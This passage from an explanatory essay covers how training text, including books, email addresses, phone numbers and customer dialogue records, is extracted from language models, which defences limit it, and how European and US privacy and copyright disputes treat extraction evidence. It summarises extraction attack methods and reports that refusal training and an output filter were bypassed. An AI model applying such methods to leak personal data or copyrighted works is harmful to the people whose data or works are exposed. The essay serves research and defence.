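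The paper's main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, a co-author of the ChatGPT and book studies above, rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The score counts a word as recovered if it lies in any five-word match between the book and any of the outputs. The researchers generated 100 outputs for every passage, and five words can easily match by chance. The prompts also contained a detailed summary of the passage, so a model could rebuild short phrases from the summary's words. Cooper wanted a matched comparison that ran the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

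Cooper is right about the headline figure. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* without copying more than 18 words in a row. A revised version of the paper breaks the score down by match length. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. But for a few books, the long matches alone cover much of the text, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning clearly recovers hidden text, but how much of a typical book it recovers is still an open question.

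### Looking for one person's data

The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT were indiscriminate. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants a particular piece of text and usually has to know some of the words around it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested how well an attacker who has the true prefix can pick the true suffix out of 20 candidates generated by GPT-Neo 1.3B. Most of the specialized membership inference methods in the study did about as well as choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. A targeted attacker therefore gains little from more sophisticated ranking methods and depends mostly on having the right prefix.

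Anyone can supply the prefix for a famous novel, but not for most text containing personal details. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, and gave seven open-weight models the 200 tokens before it. The most exposed model, GPT-J 6B, correctly produced 726 of 4,695 email addresses (15.5%), 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (16.5%) and 1,020 of 9,005 handles (11.3%). Handles had the highest count but the lowest rate, although the paper describes them as the most exposed of the three.

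The researchers then translated the English prompts into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on many languages, produced between 42% and 69% as many correct email addresses as they had in English. For GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models, which were trained mostly on English, the range was 12% to 17%. A safeguard that works only in English would miss leaks prompted in other languages.

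The exact wording of the prompts mattered more than language. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts in English, the number of correct handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. An attacker who has the exact 200 tokens before an email address has probably seen the page it came from, and can read the address there. These rates are therefore a better measure of what the models have stored than of what a stranger could learn from them. Some of the correct answers may also be guesses, since many email addresses can be worked out from a person's name and employer.

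The danger is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' records, because those records are not on the web. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied bots that handle tasks such as restaurant bookings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 dialogues from a public benchmark, which stood in for private records. At each turn, the bot writes a structured note of what the customer wants, which might include a restaurant's name, a time and a phone number. The researchers tried to recover these notes from the training data.

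When the attacker had no prior knowledge, at best 26% of the attack's top-ranked notes and about two-thirds of the individual values in them matched the training data. When the researchers supplied part of a real note, the best results rose to over 70% for notes and 100% for values. Someone who knows part of a person's travel plans might therefore get the bot to fill in the rest.

These percentages measure what share of the attacker's guesses were correct, not what share of customers' records leaked. A guess counted as correct even if it matched only part of a training note, so "Italian restaurant" could count without revealing anything about anyone. The attacker also needs to see the model's token probabilities, which some services hide. Zhang and colleagues have shown that fine-tuned bots can leak this kind of record, but we can't infer from their experiment how often deployed ones do.

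### What each defence can prevent

**Data filtering** removes sensitive text before training so that no prompt can extract it, but finding all of it is difficult. According to Nazare and colleagues, tools that scrub personal information scale poorly to huge, uncurated collections. Nasr and colleagues needed a language model as well as pattern matching to catch email addresses written with "AT" and "DOT" for the symbols. Deduplication reduces the risk from the text that remains, but it can miss short details that recur on differently worded pages.

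Refusal training, and chat training in general, stops most people who simply ask for a copyrighted book or a stranger's address, but not a determined attacker, because the memorized text is still in the weights. Meta publishes both a base and a chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could compare them. Their disputed coverage score was 92% for the base model, between 10.5% and 24.5% for the chat version, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after they fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami. These scores are probably inflated. But fine-tuning on synthetic stories had raised GPT-4o's score by only 13 points, so the flaws in the score are unlikely to explain the whole increase after fine-tuning.

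**Output filters** check a reply before the user sees it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro began to reproduce works such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, Google's filter made it return an empty response with a notice naming the book. A filter like this can block long copies of known works even when the model would produce them, but Ahmed and colleagues found a way around it. Filters are also less suited to protecting private data, because a developer who can compile a list of famous novels could hardly list every private phone number in the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

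**Differentially private training** is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. A training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

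In practice, the developer caps the influence of each record on every update to the weights and then adds random noise. Suppose $\varepsilon = 2$ and a model trained without Anna's record would produce her phone number with probability one in a billion. Adding her record can raise that probability to at most about 7.4 in a billion, plus the tiny $\delta$, whatever prompt the attacker uses.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears in several records. If Anna's number appears in ten, the factor of 7.4 becomes $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and the guarantee is practically worthless. The noise also makes training more expensive and the model less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch in this way, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorization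 in the standard 50-token test, but judged the model about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

### What developers report

Ahmed and colleagues describe that same test as the most common way to measure memorization in developers' release reports for new models, and cite the reports for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The test works well on a base model, but a chat model may score low only because it doesn't continue text when prompted, as the gap between 3.5% and 75% in the ChatGPT experiment shows.

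A release report is therefore much more informative when it includes results for the base model. For most production models, only the developer can run that test, because outsiders have neither the base model nor the training data. Even base-model results can miss a book that the model has memorized almost entirely if they are averaged over random passages. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorized *Harry Potter* to this degree.

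## Extraction as evidence in privacy and copyright disputes

Privacy and copyright disputes over language models both depend on whether a model that can reproduce a text contains that text. Both bodies of law regulate keeping information as well as disclosing it, so what a model contains can matter legally even if no user ever sees it. If a model contains someone's phone number, the company that runs it may have to answer a request for deletion. If it contains a novel, copying the weights to another server may infringe copyright.

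### Personal data in the weights

Most of the personal details that researchers have extracted were already on the public web. In the GPT-2 paper, Carlini and colleagues argued that extraction can still violate privacy, relying on philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*. In this theory, a disclosure respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information, whether or not the information was secret. Those norms cover who passes on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. When a chatbot gives strangers a phone number from a software project's page, both the recipients and the terms have changed.

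European regulators have disagreed about whether a model holds personal data before anyone extracts it. The answer determines whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the model itself.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights capture how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. None of these tokens refers to anybody, so the authority concluded that the weights hold only general patterns of language. On this view, people can demand access, correction or deletion only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and a company may lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully.

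The authority knew about extraction attacks but discounted them for two reasons. First, output that looks like personal data might match the training text by coincidence. Second, under EU case law a person is identifiable only by means that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. The authority thought extraction might be unlawful and take disproportionate effort, since an attacker needs expertise, has to get around safeguards, and can confirm a match only by comparing the output with the training data.

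The argument from tokens would apply equally to a text file. Its characters refer to nobody on their own, but the file still holds a phone number if the digits come back in the right order. Coincidence can explain a guessable email address but is unlikely to explain a ten-digit number, and matched comparisons can measure how often such coincidences happen. Extraction also doesn't always take much effort. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 first confirmed their finds by searching the web, and the queries for the ChatGPT attack cost $200. The Hamburg DPA has a stronger case when the attacker wants one particular person's details, because such an attacker usually needs to have the surrounding text already.

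In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR by national regulators, concluded that trained models are not always anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model, and very unlikely that queries would produce that data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The EDPB cites the GPT-2 paper, among other research.

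The test is strict because both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject". Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages that mention 100 million people, and ten of their phone numbers are easy to extract. The average risk is tiny, but the model fails because of those ten. The EDPB also notes that extracted personal data may be inaccurate, because the model has inferred it statistically. This is relevant to cases like GPT-2's false claim about a murder.

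However, the opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the likelihood of extraction depends heavily on the number of attempts. A phone number unlikely to appear in one response may be almost certain to appear in at least one of several thousand. Some of the evidence that the EDPB tells regulators to look for is also weak. It lists measures against overfitting, but in 2018 researchers applied the standard ones and could still extract planted secrets. Differentially private training, which the list describes as crucial, is much better evidence.

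Later guidance has moved further from Hamburg's position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner stated in a press release (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer first looks for warning signs, such as names and addresses in the training data, duplicated text, or a large number of parameters for the amount of data. In most cases the developer then has to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL includes a language model trained on unfiltered web text among its examples of models that need such a test. Extracting training text with a quick prompt demonstrates memorization, but a failed prompt doesn't rule it out.

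The CNIL also distinguishes the model from the product built around it. A developer whose model contains personal data may argue that strong safeguards take the use of the finished chatbot outside the GDPR, but must then always test the chatbot against attacks. The distinction is sensible because output filters can stop a leak without removing anything from the weights. The tests need to be rigorous, though, because researchers have repeatedly bypassed such safeguards.

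Hamburg's point about unlawful attacks may not hold either. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, let companies assume in general that people obey the law. Evidence of a concrete risk can rebut that assumption, for instance if a prohibition is poorly enforced or people have broken it in comparable situations. The EDPB also cautions against counting on attackers' lack of motivation, which weakens the argument that only researchers would go to so much trouble. But the draft may help developers because it assesses anonymity separately for each organization, so the same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. Public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

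### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

A German court has held that a language model can contain a copyrighted work. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos", according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). ChatGPT returned the lyrics, sometimes with small changes and sometimes exactly. The judges compared its output with the originals and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, even though they didn't know exactly what OpenAI had used for training.

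This inference is sound as long as the chatbot answers from its weights and not from a web search, because a prompt that gives only the song's title doesn't supply the rest of the lyrics, and a whole chorus is too long to guess. The judges then held that the memorized lyrics were legally copies, because users could retrieve them through the chatbot. It made no difference that the model stores them as probabilities, or that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

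EU law has an exception for text and data mining that lets companies copy works to analyse them. The judges accepted that the exception covers assembling a training set, but ruled that it does not cover the copies that training leaves in the model. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, to disclose how it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages.

The judges also held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's output. Meese reports that they said responsibility could pass to a user who "provokes" an infringing output, but that a plain request for a song's chorus did not count as provocation. The ruling is not final, and a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists it as pending before Munich's higher regional court. GEMA also sued Suno, which makes a music generator, before the same judges over musical compositions.

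Also in November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) treats the two judgments as the first to focus on whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. It also warns against generalizing about what models memorize, even about a single model. Researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, so image models can memorize too. But a model may have memorized one picture and not another, so neither judgment settles what other models contain.

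The EU's highest court may not resolve the matter for Germany soon. The Munich judges saw no need to refer their case to it and pointed to a pending one, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on that case on 3 November 2026 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He considers the two questions about training inadmissible, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Nothing indicates that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and in his view training isn't an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers.

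Szpunar also discussed training, including a subsection on "the trained model in itself", but he did so in a part of the opinion that he calls hypothetical. The part he considers relevant is about a chatbot that retrieves news articles from the web while answering, which doesn't require memorization. His opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the judges follow it, they can decide the case without ruling on whether a model contains its training data.

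### Fair use and the evidence from ordinary chats

American disputes have mostly been about fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. The plaintiffs in both cases had little or no evidence of extraction.

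In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors didn't claim that the chatbot Claude had given anyone copies of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed that the model had retained compressed copies, but noted that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Memorization alone therefore didn't defeat fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, even prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models regurgitate text produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria therefore saw no reason to think that readers could use Llama in place of the books. He also emphasized that the authors had offered little evidence of other harm to their market.

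The results might have differed with other books. Cooper and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. They found memorized passages in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, though some were quotations from older sources. An author of a book like *Harry Potter* could have shown the judge far more memorized text.

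The *New York Times* used text extracted from GPT-4 as evidence when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints one example, in which the model continued an investigative article about New York's taxi industry for several paragraphs. The output dropped the word "signature" before "yellow cabs" and skipped some sentences about the city's mayors, but otherwise stayed close to the original. The newspaper's prompts ranged from one sentence to several paragraphs of an article. OpenAI replied that this prompting was misuse of its product and "not typical or allowed user activity".

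OpenAI later supported that reply with figures in a brief of 23 October 2026. It told the court that its expert had searched 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations and identified 24 cases of word-for-word copying. Experts working for the publishers, it added, had arrived at similarly low rates. These figures come from PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

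In their brief of the same day, the publishers focus on the purpose of the copying. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that both the newspapers and the chatbots deliver news to readers. They also say that the defendants' experts admitted the models didn't need news articles to generalize. As of late October, the court had not decided either side's motions.

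If the count of 24 instances is right, regurgitation is rare in ordinary use, at about one conversation in 830,000. A billion conversations at that rate would still contain about 1,200 instances. How far to trust the rate depends on how long a match the expert required and whether near-verbatim copies counted. More importantly, the rate depends not only on what the model has memorized but also on what OpenAI's safeguards block and what people ask for. Few users ask ChatGPT to recite an old newspaper article, so a model could have memorized thousands of articles and still produce a rate this low.

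The figure is still relevant. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed a brief in the same litigation in support of neither party. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that whether a use is transformative depends on outputs "under realistic conditions". He is right to look at ordinary use when judging harm to a newspaper's market, since readers won't cancel their subscriptions because a researcher can extract an article with great effort. But a low rate in ordinary use doesn't show whether the article is in the model.

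### When a model counts as a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a work if it is possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work from the model. On their account, memorization happens during training, before anyone types a prompt, and regurgitation is only a symptom of it. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it in the sense of the US Copyright Act. They take no position on whether such copies infringe, because fair use may still excuse them.

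Opponents of extraction evidence reply that the right prompt can get any text out of anything. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes the *Times*'s copyright, because if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the digits into English, you can find the day's lead article. To encode an article of 6,000 characters, at eight bits each, you would need to measure the toothpick to more than 14,000 decimal digits, but physical measurement reaches the width of an atom after about nine. You would have to supply the other digits yourself, so the article would come from the "prompt" and not from the toothpick. A proper test has to rule out cases like this, where the prompt supplies the text. By contrast, Lemley and Cooper show Llama 3.1 70B continuing *Harry Potter* word for word from "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". That prompt contains almost nothing of what follows, so the information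 has to be in the weights.

The reply to OpenAI's argument about misuse is therefore right that an unusual prompt can reveal a memorized article but can't add it to the model after training. This doesn't mean the law must treat the weights as a copy, a question no US court has decided. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because a company trained it on copyrighted books.

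Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, and to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and states that he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper co-wrote both articles and many of the extraction studies they rely on.

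Their prediction fits the Munich case, where a simple request was enough. It's much harder to apply to a work that a model has memorized but rarely produces. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only a small part of the book can be reliably extracted word for word, even with 100,000 queries per passage. A court would have to decide how many queries still count as straightforward and how much of the book must be extracted. Privacy regulators use a much lower threshold, since any significant chance of extraction is enough under the EDPB's test. A regulator could therefore find that a model contains a person's phone number even if a court finds that it doesn't contain a novel.

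A court using a functional test also has to decide whether to test the chatbot or the model's weights. If it tests the chatbot, a filter could lead it to find that the company holds no copy, even though the filter does not change the weights. Testing the weights directly avoids this problem, but for most production models only the developer can do it, so authors would need a court order to obtain the evidence.
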